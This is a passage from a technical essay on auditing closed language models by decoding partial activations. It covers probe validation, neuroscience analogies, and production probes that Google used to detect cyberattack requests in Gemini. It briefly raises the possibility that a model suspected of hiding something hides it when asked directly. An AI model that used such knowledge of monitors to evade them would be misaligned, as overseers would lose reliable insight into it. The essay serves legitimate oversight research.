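ViT-S/32, the narrowest of the three, needed about 115 units for the pet breeds, the same as for the ten kinds of object. On the easier tasks, VGG16 and ResNet50 needed the same number of units, although one model's layer is twice as wide as the other's. Tasks with about 100 classes needed several times as many. An auditor should therefore consider the number of units and the difficulty of the question more than the percentage of units recorded.

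As Nanda and colleagues dropped units, a few classes lost much of their accuracy while the others lost little, a difference the overall accuracy didn't show. A decoder for false statements could likewise keep a good average accuracy but fail on one kind of falsehood, so the auditor should check each kind separately.

Contrary to what the simple theory suggests, their decoders trained on random projections did significantly worse than those trained on the same number of random units. This is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projections approximately preserve distances, not that a decoder will be accurate after a fixed amount of training. An auditor who plans to request projections should first compare them with single units on an open model.

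More recent tests cover language models that turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on 26 tasks. After losing a random half of their units, the models kept about 95% of their performance in classifying texts and 90% in retrieving relevant documents. This was partly because many units were harmful. In one model, removing any one of 430 of its 1,024 units slightly improved the results. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping random units worked about as well as keeping the first ones.

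The example audit removes 90% of the units, which is a harder test. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) reports that randomly removing units has little effect until at least 70% of them are gone. Beyond that point, the results depend on the task. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) reduced both the number of units and the precision of each value. One model with 3,584 units largely kept its classification performance with 32 units at 4 bits each, but its retrieval performance had already begun to fall at 1,024 units.

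These results are encouraging for decoding whether a prompt contains a false statement, which is also a form of classification. But they come from embedding models, which developers train specifically to summarise a text in one vector, and most of the tasks tested obvious properties, such as whether a review is positive. When Takeshita and colleagues removed units from the vectors that language models use to predict the next token, performance on some tasks fell sharply.

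Recording more units at lower precision may also help. Kisako and colleagues found that, for most kinds of task, vectors with more units and coarser values did better than vectors of the same size with fewer units and finer values. The example audit's 13 megabytes hold 820 units per layer at 16 bits each, or 3,280 at 4 bits. In the earlier example of an evenly spread feature, the extra units would raise d′ from 1.9 to 3.8 and the possible accuracy from 83% to 97%, if rounding adds little noise. The rounding levels have to suit the data, because a few units with extreme values can take up most of the range and leave few levels for the rest. Kisako and colleagues handled this by choosing levels that each covered about the same number of values.

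### Which layers to read

Reading some layers of the residual stream reveals a lot about the layers in between, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. If an auditor reads the stream after every fourth layer, the difference between the readings after layers 4 and 8 is the sum of what layers 5 to 8 added. A signal added by layer 6 is still there after layer 8 unless layer 7 or 8 removes it.

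An auditor who reads only every fourth layer can't tell which of the four layers since the last reading added a signal, or whether it came from an attention part or a feed-forward part. The auditor also misses signals that appear and disappear between readings. For example, if layer 5 adds 3 to a unit and layer 7 subtracts 3, the readings after layers 4 and 8 show no change, even if layer 6 used the value. Reading every fourth layer is therefore a good way to find what information persists, but a poor way to learn how the model computes it.

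*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) shows that the choice of layers to record depends on the property being studied. Decoders could identify the word a model was reading mainly from early layers, but they could identify its grammatical form from layers throughout the model, so an auditor who recorded only late layers would identify the form well but the word poorly. The study also supports recording the residual stream instead of the output of a single component. In the middle layers, accuracy at identifying words was about 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream but only 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs.

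With a fixed amount of data, more layers mean fewer units in each. The table shows the options for 3,280 numbers per prompt, again for an evenly spread feature that would have a d′ of 6 in the full layer:

| Layers read | Units per layer | d′ within one layer | Possible accuracy from one layer | Chance of missing a one-unit feature in a given layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,280 | 3.8 | 97% | 60% |
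| 4 | 820 | 1.9 | 83% | 90% |
| 16 | 205 | 0.95 | 68% | 97% |
| 64 | 51 | 0.47 | 59% | 99% |

Combining layers recovers some of the loss, though perhaps not much, because neighbouring layers hold largely the same running sum. Four layers is a reasonable compromise when the auditor doesn't know where a property appears. The auditor could ask for one early layer, two near the middle and the last, since the middle layers usually work best and the last may be enough to detect lies.

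The auditor also has to decide whether to read the same units in every layer. Reading the same 820 units shows exactly how each one changes from layer to layer. Drawing a new set for each layer covers about 34% of the stream's units at least once instead of 10%, so it is more likely to catch a feature that stays on one unit throughout. New sets are usually better for decoding.

### Which tokens to read

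Recording every token position adds even more data than recording every layer. Reading every token of four 500-token prompts produces as many vectors as reading only the last token of 2,000 prompts. The auditor could first read a few prompts at every token to see where a property becomes decodable, then read only the useful positions in the rest.

"The last prompt token" is ambiguous. Chat software adds its own markers around a user's text, so the last token the user wrote may not be the last one the model processes before answering. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined a GLM model whose template ends with a short marker that opens its reasoning. It compared activations just before the marker with those at the end of it, on 64 maths problems in each of 11 languages. The average cosine similarity was only 0.645, where 1 would mean the same direction, so a decoder trained at one position might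 not work at the other. The terms of an audit should therefore name the token and specify the template, and the developer should not change either during the audit.

### Rotating the subset rebuilds the layer

The calculations so far assume that the auditor sees the same 820 units of a layer on every run. If the developer lets the auditor rerun the same prompts and record different units each time, the auditor can recover the whole layer. A layer of 8,192 units divides into ten groups of at most 820, so combining the recordings from ten runs of the 2,000 prompts gives the auditor every unit's activation on every prompt.

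This works because a model's activations, unlike an animal's neural activity, barely change when the input is repeated. The Simons Foundation's article describes neuroscientists' efforts to combine recordings from different days, which require statistical methods to align the data. An auditor needs only the same model, prompts and software, plus a few units recorded more than once to check that nothing has changed.

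If the developer draws a new random subset for each run instead of letting the auditor choose, covering the layer takes more runs. Ten draws cover about 65% of the layer, 44 draws cover 99%, and after 86 draws fewer than one unit remains unseen on average. The auditor can still combine the runs if the units' identities are hidden. Two columns that agree on all 2,000 prompts almost certainly come from the same unit, so the auditor can remove duplicates and keep the rest, and a linear decoder works equally well without the labels.

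New random projections have the same effect. Ten sets of 820 projections give 8,200 equations for 8,192 unknown activations on each prompt. If the auditor knows the projection weights, solving the equations gives every activation, apart from rounding errors. If the developer keeps the weights secret but uses the same ones for all prompts, the auditor still gets the whole layer up to an invertible linear map, which is enough for a linear decoder.

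The audit reads four of the 64 layers at a time, so rotating through the layers as well takes 16 times as many runs. That makes 160 runs of each prompt and about 2.1 gigabytes of data at two bytes per number, a fiftieth of the size of the model's weights.

A limit on the total number of runs changes the choice. If the auditor may run only 2,000 prompts, including repeats, recording ten subsets of units on each prompt leaves 200 different prompts, with the four chosen layers complete on each. That is better for finding out whether a feature is concentrated in a few units, but worse for measuring dimensionality or covering many kinds of falsehood. The auditor could use 200 runs to record the full layers on 20 prompts and check for units with extreme values, then use the other 1,800 to record a fixed subset on new prompts.

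Both sides should settle whether the recorded units can change between runs before the audit begins. If a developer agrees to "10% of the units" without fixing which ones, it has in effect agreed to release whole layers, because an auditor can repeat the prompts and record different units each time. To make the limit hold, the developer has to use the same subset every time, or at least whenever a prompt is repeated. But a fixed subset lets the developer know in advance what the auditor will see, so the auditor should insist on a random draw that the developer can't influence.

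## Training a decoder on partial activations and checking it

Fitting a decoder takes little compute. Most of the work is checking that its score reflects something in the model rather than a quirk of the training prompts.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Suppose the auditor labels 100 prompts, with y = 1 for those that contain a false statement and y = −1 for the rest, and reads 820 units. A decoder that fits the labels exactly has to satisfy one equation per prompt:

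b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈₂₀x₈₂₀ = y

That makes 100 equations in 821 unknowns. Unless the activations on one prompt are a weighted sum of those on the others, the equations have a solution for any set of labels, including labels assigned by coin toss. With 8,192 units, there are even more ways to fit the labels.

More prompts help less than one might expect. If the points have no special arrangement, a standard theorem in geometry shows that a flat boundary can separate half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as weights, which is 1,642 prompts for 821 weights. If the auditor trains on 1,400 of the 2,000 prompts and keeps 600 for testing, the decoder can still separate almost any labelling of the 1,400.

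### From labels to a test score

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested whether a decoder could tell, from the residual stream at the last prompt token, if Llama 3.3 70B was about to ask a clarifying question or respond in some other way. Each of the 100 prompts asked for something mildly at odds with the model's trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and responded in some other way on 58. The decoder had 8,192 inputs and only 100 prompts, but Jalal-Kamali took enough precautions for the study to serve as a model for auditors.

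Training a decoder requires labels from a source other than the activations. Here, other AI models judged each response, and the most common verdict became the label. The judges agreed only moderately on these prompts, with a kappa of 0.53 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The majority verdict was more stable than that suggests. When Jalal-Kamali regenerated 50 of the responses on a local copy of the model, 48 got the same label as before.

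Jalal-Kamali then divided the prompts into five parts with the same mix of labels, trained the decoder on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. Prompts that resemble each other must all go in either the training set or the test set. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote four versions of each physics problem and always held out all four together, because a decoder trained on three of them could classify the fourth by its resemblance to the others.

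The auditor then fits the decoder with a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Logistic regression, the usual choice, minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_Q²)

where the sum runs over the training prompts. The first term falls as the scores match the labels better. The second discourages the decoder from using large weights to fit a handful of odd prompts. A larger λ means a stronger penalty, and the auditor has to choose it without looking at the test prompts. Jalal-Kamali did this with a second round of splitting inside each training set, which is called nested cross-validation.

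An auditor should choose the layer using only the training data, as with λ, because the best of many layers can score well by luck. If 20 layers all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 59% on 100 test prompts. Jalal-Kamali instead reported every layer tested. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that chance is 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. Picking the best of 20 layers probably inflates the peak only slightly, since so many layers scored nearly as well. Sampling error matters more, because the standard error with 100 prompts is about 3.5 points.

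### Controls

A shuffle test measures how well the whole procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer and reran the procedure each time, including the choice of λ. From layer 16 onward, the real labels scored higher than all 200 shuffles. That gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can produce. An auditor who reports only the best layer should compare its score with the best layer's score in each shuffle.

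Shuffling rules out luck, but the decoder could still be relying on information about the prompt, such as its ambiguity, that almost any language model's activations would contain. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of decoder on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had not produced any of the responses. This decoder reached 0.72, about 60% of the larger model's margin over chance. The remaining 14 points may reflect what the larger model was about to do, or some of them may come from its more detailed representation of the prompt. The example auditor can run this control without the developer's help, because small open models are free to download.

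Output probabilities are another useful baseline. Mishra and colleagues trained a decoder to predict whether changing an irrelevant detail in a problem, such as the floor area of a laboratory, would lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the decoder reached an AUROC of 0.760 on held-out problems. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.651. Another, which used only the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities, reached 0.727, and Mishra and colleagues judged it on par with the decoder. For some questions, an auditor who can get output probabilities may gain little from activations.

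They also froze a decoder and tested it on 15 problems they wrote after training it. The AUROC was 0.820 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so part of the overall score probably came from telling the types apart. A decoder for false statements could similarly score higher by telling topics apart if most of the false statements were about medicine and most of the true ones about sport.

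### Accuracy against the number of units

Neuroscientists draw a neuron-dropping curve to learn whether more neurons would help. They train decoders on random subsets of the recorded neurons and plot accuracy against subset size. Several studies found that the curve flattened at about 50 neurons, and one concluded that larger recordings could not improve the control of prosthetic devices. In *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, Lebedev (2014) used simulated neurons to show how such a plateau can arise when there is no real limit.

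Each simulated neuron carried the same signal plus noise. When Lebedev drew subsets from a fixed set of 50 neurons, accuracy seemed to level off as subset size approached 50, and the scatter between subsets shrank. When he drew subsets of the same sizes from 5,000 similar neurons, accuracy kept improving well beyond 50. The first result was misleading because large subsets of a small set contain mostly the same neurons (any two subsets of 49 out of 50 share at least 48).

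In the example audit, two random subsets of 82 units share about 10% of their members, while two subsets of 780 share about 95%. The spread between subsets is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty when the subsets are large. It's safer to judge the trend from subsets of up to about 400 units and to treat the point at 820 as a single measurement.

Average accuracy can also rise smoothly with the number of units, as if each contributed a little, when the units actually contribute very unequally. Suppose one unit out of 50 gives 90% accuracy alone and the other 49 are pure noise. A random subset of 10 includes the good unit a fifth of the time, so the average accuracy is 58%. It rises to 70% for 25 units and 90% for all 50.

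Lebedev recommends two more plots for this reason. One shows how well each unit does alone. The other is a ranked curve, which adds units in order from best to worst. In the example with one good unit, the ranked curve would reach 90% with the first unit and stay there. In Lebedev's main simulation, the best 30 to 50 neurons did almost as well as the whole population, whether it had 50, 500 or 5,000 neurons. But the best neurons out of 5,000 outperformed the best out of 500.

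If someone claims that a given number of units is enough, an auditor should demand all three plots and the size of the set from which the subsets were drawn. The units have to be ranked on training prompts only, because ranking them on the test prompts would favor units that scored well by chance. Among 820 units of pure noise, the best one would score about 66% on 100 test prompts.

The units that rank highest for one question may not be the best for another. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) found that the best 30% of the neurons they recorded held 90% of the information for telling one pair of movement directions apart, but the same neurons held only about 55% for a neighbouring pair. Similarly, if a developer offers the units that best detect one kind of lie, those units may be much worse at detecting another kind.

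### When more units really stop helping

Decoding can also reach a true limit. Let d′ be the separation of the two classes in units of noise, and let I be its square. If the noise is independent across units, I has no limit, because N units give I = cN, where c is the average contribution of each unit.

Now put the decoder's output on a scale where the two classes lie one unit apart. The variance of the noise on that scale is 1/I, which is 1/(cN) for independent noise. Suppose there is also a disturbance that changes all the units in exactly the same pattern as the property itself. No choice of weights can tell this disturbance from a real change in the property, so it adds a fixed variance, 1/I∞, however many units the auditor reads. The variances add up, which gives

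I(N) = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

Neuroscientists call such shared disturbances information-limiting correlations. Information first grows in proportion to N, reaches half its limit at N = I∞/c, and then slows down. To find where it reaches 95%, set I(N) = 0.95 I∞. Then 1/(cN) = (1/0.95 − 1)/I∞ = 1/(19 I∞), so

N = 19 I∞/c

For example, let c = 0.01 and I∞ = 9. The auditor's 820 units give I = 4.3, which allows 85% accuracy, and the full layer of 8,192 units gives 8.1, which allows 92%. Reaching 95% of I∞ would take 17,100 units, about twice as many as the layer has. Reading a tenth of the units gives the auditor more than half of the layer's information, compared with a tenth if the noise were independent.

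Accuracy is a poor measure for finding such a limit because it flattens near 100% even when information keeps growing. Plotting 1/I against 1/N works better because the formula becomes a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. If the line meets the axis at zero, there is no sign of a limit.

### Evidence from the mouse brain

Kafashan and colleagues ran this test on the primary visual cortex of four mice. The mice watched faint striped patterns drift in one of eight directions, with hundreds of repeats of each direction. A microscope recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in 16 sessions. Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons, but it grew in proportion to that number when the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise. Plots of 1/I against 1/N were almost perfectly straight and met the vertical axis above zero in every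 session.

Kafashan and colleagues estimated from the fitted curves that tens of thousands of neurons are needed to hold 95% of the information about direction. Their conservative estimate is about 48,000 of the 283,000 to 655,500 neurons in this part of the mouse brain. That estimate is about 150 times the number of neurons they recorded, and they acknowledge that information might grow differently in larger populations.

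Later work has questioned whether there is a limit. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (*High precision coding in visual cortex*, 2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons and decoded orientation differences as small as 0.35°, almost 100 times smaller than mice can tell apart in behavioural tests. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, 2026) reanalysed that group's recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in five mice. They found that the strongest shared noise overlaps with the signal, but not enough to impose a limit. In one mouse, they estimated that information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. This is also an extrapolation, because the claim concerns populations far larger than those recorded.

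A model's layer has a known and fairly small size, so an auditor can estimate how much information the unseen nine tenths would add without settling this dispute. Going from 820 units to 8,192 would multiply the information by 10 if the noise were independent, by about 3.3 under Moosavi and colleagues' square-root growth, and by 1.9 in the example with a limit. The auditor can see which pattern fits best between 50 and 400 units, then extend it to the full layer. This method is best tried first on an open model, where the auditor can check the estimate against the true answer.

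### What plays the part of noise in a model

Most of the noise for a decoder trained on a model's activations comes from differences in topic, length and wording between prompts with the same label. With enough labelled prompts, the decoder can learn to ignore these differences if they affect the units in a different pattern from the property it is trained to detect.

Other noise limits what any decoder can recover. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that a brain cannot have more information than it receives, so a large population of neurons fed by a much smaller one must hold redundant copies. Similarly, if neither a model's prompt nor its training data settles whether a claim is false, none of its units can hold the answer. If the model has the fact wrong, every unit that represents the claim's truth may carry the same error.

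When the label describes what the model will do, randomness in the reply also limits the decoder's accuracy. If the model has a 70% chance of asking a clarifying question on some prompt, the activations at the last prompt token can reveal that chance but not the outcome, so even an ideal decoder will be wrong 30% of the time on that prompt. Label errors also lower measured accuracy. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect decoder will appear to be right only 95% of the time.

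The limit on the decoder's score depends on the prompts as well as the model. An auditor can raise the score by using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, but the decoder may then do worse on ordinary prompts, where everything else varies too. A shortage of labels can also be mistaken for a limit, because the decoder has to learn another weight for each added unit. If the curve of score against number of units flattens much earlier when the auditor trains on half the prompts, more labels would probably help.

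### Decoding compared with asking

For many questions, a simpler method is to ask the model. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared the two methods at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in passages, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They asked the model by adding a yes-or-no question and comparing the scores of "Yes" and "No".

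Asking the model was hard to beat with few labels, but linear decoders could outperform it with enough labels, and by a wide margin for wrong answers. The most label-efficient method combined the two by putting the question after the passage and training a decoder on the activations at the last token. This suits the example audit, where the auditor writes the prompts and reads the activations at that token. But if the auditor suspects the model of hiding something, the added question could itself prompt the model to hide it. Tillman and Mossing spent little effort on wording the question and didn't let the model reason before answering, so asking could do better than it did in their tests.

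*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports how decoders perform on real traffic. The researchers trained decoders to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained mostly on short prompts and tested on other kinds of prompts. The table compares a simple linear decoder that averages its score over all tokens, an improved decoder that takes the highest score over short windows of tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt.

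| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed | False alarms on very long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, average over tokens | 14% | 63% | 99% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Improved decoder | 9% | 26% | 3% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 14% | 6% | 21% | 0.7% |

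The simple decoder missed almost every attack in the very long prompts because a short request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the highest-scoring window instead fixed this without training on long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much. Neither decoder did well on disguised attacks.

Decoders are used in production mainly because they cost little to run. The model has already computed the activations, so the improved decoder costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as querying Gemini. The researchers got their lowest error by using the decoder for clear cases and querying Gemini 2.5 Flash about the uncertain 8%, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed decoders of this kind in Gemini. An auditor has less reason to worry about cost, and can both query the model and decode its activations on every prompt. Cases where the two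 results disagree would be worth examining more closely.

### Help from other models and earlier recordings

Labels can be hard to get for a closed model, for instance if the auditor wants to detect unsafe replies that the model rarely gives. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained decoders on one open model and applied them unchanged to another, so the second model needed no labels. The models' units don't correspond, so the researchers described each input by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred reference prompts, or anchors. Both models process the same anchors, so the decoder's inputs correspond even if the models' widths differ.

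The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models in each test. For each target, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose decoder transferred best to the other source models.

| What the decoder predicts | Labelled training examples | Ordinary decoder trained on the target | Decoder carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | About 490 | 0.894 | 0.731 |
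| Correct option, exam questions (MMLU) | About 470 | 0.948 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, science questions (SciQ) | 600 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe reply, curated prompts (BeaverTails) | 600 | 0.965 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, real conversations (Toxic-chat) | 600 | 0.886 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct (MATH) | 2,000 | 0.779 | 0.780 |

A few hundred labels were therefore enough for good decoders on most of these tasks, at least with access to whole layers. Only the first three tasks use the last prompt token. The others use tokens the model generates, which the example audit does not allow.

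Decoders sometimes failed to transfer even though their results on the source model gave no sign of a problem. Transferred decoders for maths solutions scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, though a decoder trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.79. On TruthfulQA, every decoder transferred to Llama 3.2 3B scored near chance, while the model's own decoder worked well. An auditor should keep at least a few dozen labelled prompts from the closed model to catch such failures.

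Bakker and Louizos used every unit and, in their main method, every layer. A version they tested that reads only one layer did about as well. That version might work with partial access, because a random sample of units roughly preserves angles, but someone would first need to try it on an open model with 820 units.

Earlier, fuller recordings of the same system can also help. In *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces*, Kao, Ryu and Shenoy (2017) worked with two monkeys that moved a cursor using signals from electrodes in the motor cortex. Such electrodes fail over the years, which the researchers simulated by ignoring 110 of one monkey's 192 electrodes and 60 of the other's 96. One decoder was trained from scratch on the remaining electrodes. The other kept a model of how the neurons' joint activity changes from moment to moment, which it had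 learned from all the electrodes at least two years earlier, and relearned only how the remaining electrodes relate to that activity.

With the remembered model, the first monkey hit 19.4 targets a minute instead of 6.0, and the second hit 13.9 instead of 8.0. If a fully working system reaches 35 targets a minute, the model recovered 46% of the shortfall for the first monkey and 22% for the second. The method depends on the task staying much the same, and Kao and colleagues warn that it may fail on a new task with different dynamics.

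An auditor could do something similar after a short period of full access, such as a visit to the developer's offices. From recordings of whole layers, even without labels, the auditor could learn how the units vary together and so which combinations of the 820 units best reflect the main directions of the full layer. The decoder would then have less to learn from labels. This helps little once labels are plentiful, because a linear estimate of the missing units is only a weighted sum of the 820, and the decoder could learn the same weights directly. The auditor would also have to recheck the relationships between units after every update to the model.

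### What a null result permits

If a decoder does no better than chance, the property may be absent, it may be represented in units the auditor can't see, or the auditor may have too few labels. A positive control helps distinguish these explanations. The auditor runs the same procedure, with the same units and number of labels, on a property of similar difficulty that the model is known to represent. If the decoder fails on that property too, its failure on the original one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

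An auditor who finds no misses can put an upper bound on the decoder's miss rate. Suppose a decoder with a fixed threshold catches all 100 held-out prompts that contain false statements. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% at p = 2.95%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. For n prompts without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.3% takes about 1,000 prompts.

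The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts are really 25 statements in four wordings each, the effective sample size may be closer to 25, which would raise the bound to about 11%. The auditor also has to report the false alarms, because flagging every prompt would also produce zero misses.

The bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. Google's simple linear decoder missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones, and testing it on more short prompts would not have revealed the difference.

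## Judging claims about mechanism from incomplete recordings

Even if the auditor's decoder for false statements passes every check, the model's answers may not depend on what the decoder reads, as Darade and Thorat found with their arithmetic transformers.

### Present but not used

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. The researchers took a linear decoder that tells true statements from false ones and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the decoder's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to it. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

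Next, the researchers removed sets of features and counted how often the model's output flipped while its text stayed coherent. Removing features that ranked high for both the decoder and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the decoder flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The decoder relied partly on features that the model hardly used, and the decoder's weights alone didn't show which ones.

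Activations can also affect a model's answer when a decoder recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing the activations of certain middle-layer tokens changed the model's count, even though decoders recovered little about the count from those tokens. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a decoder's failure that the units play no part in the answer.

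### Two circuits that look alike at 5% coverage

Some neuroscientists go further than decoding. They fit a model of how activity changes over time to the neurons they recorded, then study the fitted model in place of the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this method on two artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew. Each network had 500 neurons and kept a running total of an input signal. Both followed the equation

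τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here z is the neurons' activity, J contains the connection strengths between them, u is the input signal, and b sets how strongly that signal reaches each neuron. A single neuron's activity fades with time constant τ.

One network was a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself. Each eigenvalue λ of J measures how strongly one pattern reinforces itself, and that pattern fades with time constant τ/(1 − λ). The largest eigenvalue was 0.999, so one pattern lasted about 1,000τ. All the others were 0.2, so the remaining patterns faded with time constant 1.25τ. The input pushed activity along the slow pattern, where its effects added up.

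The other network was a feedforward chain. All its eigenvalues were zero, so no pattern sustained itself. Each pattern passed its activity to the next, and the network held the signal until it reached the end of the chain.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of each network's neurons and fitted a linear model with five internal variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a single slow pattern that lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Earlier researchers had counted a network as an approximate line attractor if that ratio was above two. By that standard both networks were line attractors, but the chain was not actually one.

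### Why hidden neurons look like a slow pattern

A model with five variables is too small to contain a long chain, so it can hold a memory for a long time only if one of its variables sustains itself. Fitting the model to a long-lasting memory therefore produces a self-sustaining variable, whether or not the circuit has one.

The error is easiest to calculate in a network driven only by random noise, which Qian and colleagues also analysed. Suppose they record a single neuron for a long time and fit a one-neuron model with a self-connection of strength a. Let V be the neuron's variance, and σ² the variance it would have without any input from other neurons. Their equations then give

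a = 1 − σ²/V, so the fitted time constant is τ/(1 − a) = τV/σ²

The fitted time constant therefore depends only on the neuron's variance. The last neuron in a simple 500-neuron chain receives noise built up along the whole chain, so its variance is about 25σ². The fit gives it a self-connection of 0.96 and a time constant of 25τ, although its true self-connection is zero. Qian and colleagues call this a "spurious autapse" (in biology, an autapse is a neuron's connection to itself). They proved that if the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain gets longer, the fitted model approaches a perfect line attractor.

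Symmetric networks, in which any two neurons influence each other equally, don't have this problem. Activity in one pattern doesn't drive another, so noise gives each pattern a variance of σ²/(1 − λ), which is proportional to its time constant, and the patterns with high variance are the slow ones. No neuron can vary more than the slowest pattern does, so the fit can't produce a time constant longer than the longest true one. The fit can also recover a real line attractor from a small sample if the slow pattern is spread over many neurons and fades slowly enough.

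The false patterns also appeared outside chains. In nonlinear networks, four different fitting methods produced mechanisms that the original network didn't have, including endless oscillations. Adding units to the fitted model to stand in for the unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem.

Qian and colleagues advise against inferring a mechanism from a good fit. They also warn about the common practice of choosing the smallest model that explains enough of the variance, because small models favour attractors. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* likewise warns that a model can reproduce neural activity well without capturing the underlying dynamics. Qian and colleagues say the obvious test is to disturb the activity directly and observe what follows. They leave open how precisely researchers would have to target the disturbance, since a push near the start of a chain, for instance,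 would also have long-lasting effects.

An auditor's main risk comes from fitting a model to how the same recorded units change over many generated tokens. The model might make it look as if those units maintain information themselves, when the transformer is instead retrieving it by attending to earlier tokens, in layers the auditor can't read.

### What it costs to establish a mechanism

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out which claims about mechanism an experiment can establish and how many trials it needs. They start from a design, which specifies what the experimenter can set and what they can record. Each claim is that some quantity is above a threshold, for example that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it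 must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

The cost depends on the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Among these, the hardest to rule out is the one whose data would look most like the data from the true mechanism. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against that closest rival, when the experimenter divides the trials between the available experiments in the best way:

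D* = max over w, min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over the rivals, wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under θ to its probability under θ′.

If D* is zero, some rival produces the same data as the true mechanism, or data arbitrarily close to it. A rule that asserts the claim 60% of the time when the true mechanism produces the data must also assert it 60% of the time when the rival does, even though the claim is then false. A valid rule with α = 5% can therefore assert the true claim at most 5% of the time, however many trials are run.

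If D* is positive, a rule that is sure to assert the true claim eventually has to collect evidence of at least log(1/α) against every rival. Each trial supplies D* at best, so

average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

For α = 5%, log(1/α) is about 3.0. If the claim is that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time and the true rate is 98%, the closest rival has a rate of 90%, so D* is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.051. The experiment then needs at least 58 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, D* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. He and colleagues proved that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can get close to this minimum when α is very small.

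### What behaviour and partial recordings can't show

To test the theory, He and colleagues chose integrated information, φ, because they could calculate it exactly and behaviour doesn't determine it. φ measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. One contested theory identifies φ with consciousness, but the results about measurement don't depend on that theory.

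One comparison used two small networks of on/off units. In the parity network, each of four units turns on when an odd number of the other three are on, and follows this rule 78% to 85% of the time. In the feedforward chain, each unit copies the one before it. φ is 0.28 bits for the parity network and zero for the chain. But if an experimenter sets an input unit and reads an output unit two steps later, the two match 57.8% of the time in both networks. D* is therefore zero for this experiment, and its results provide no evidence about φ.

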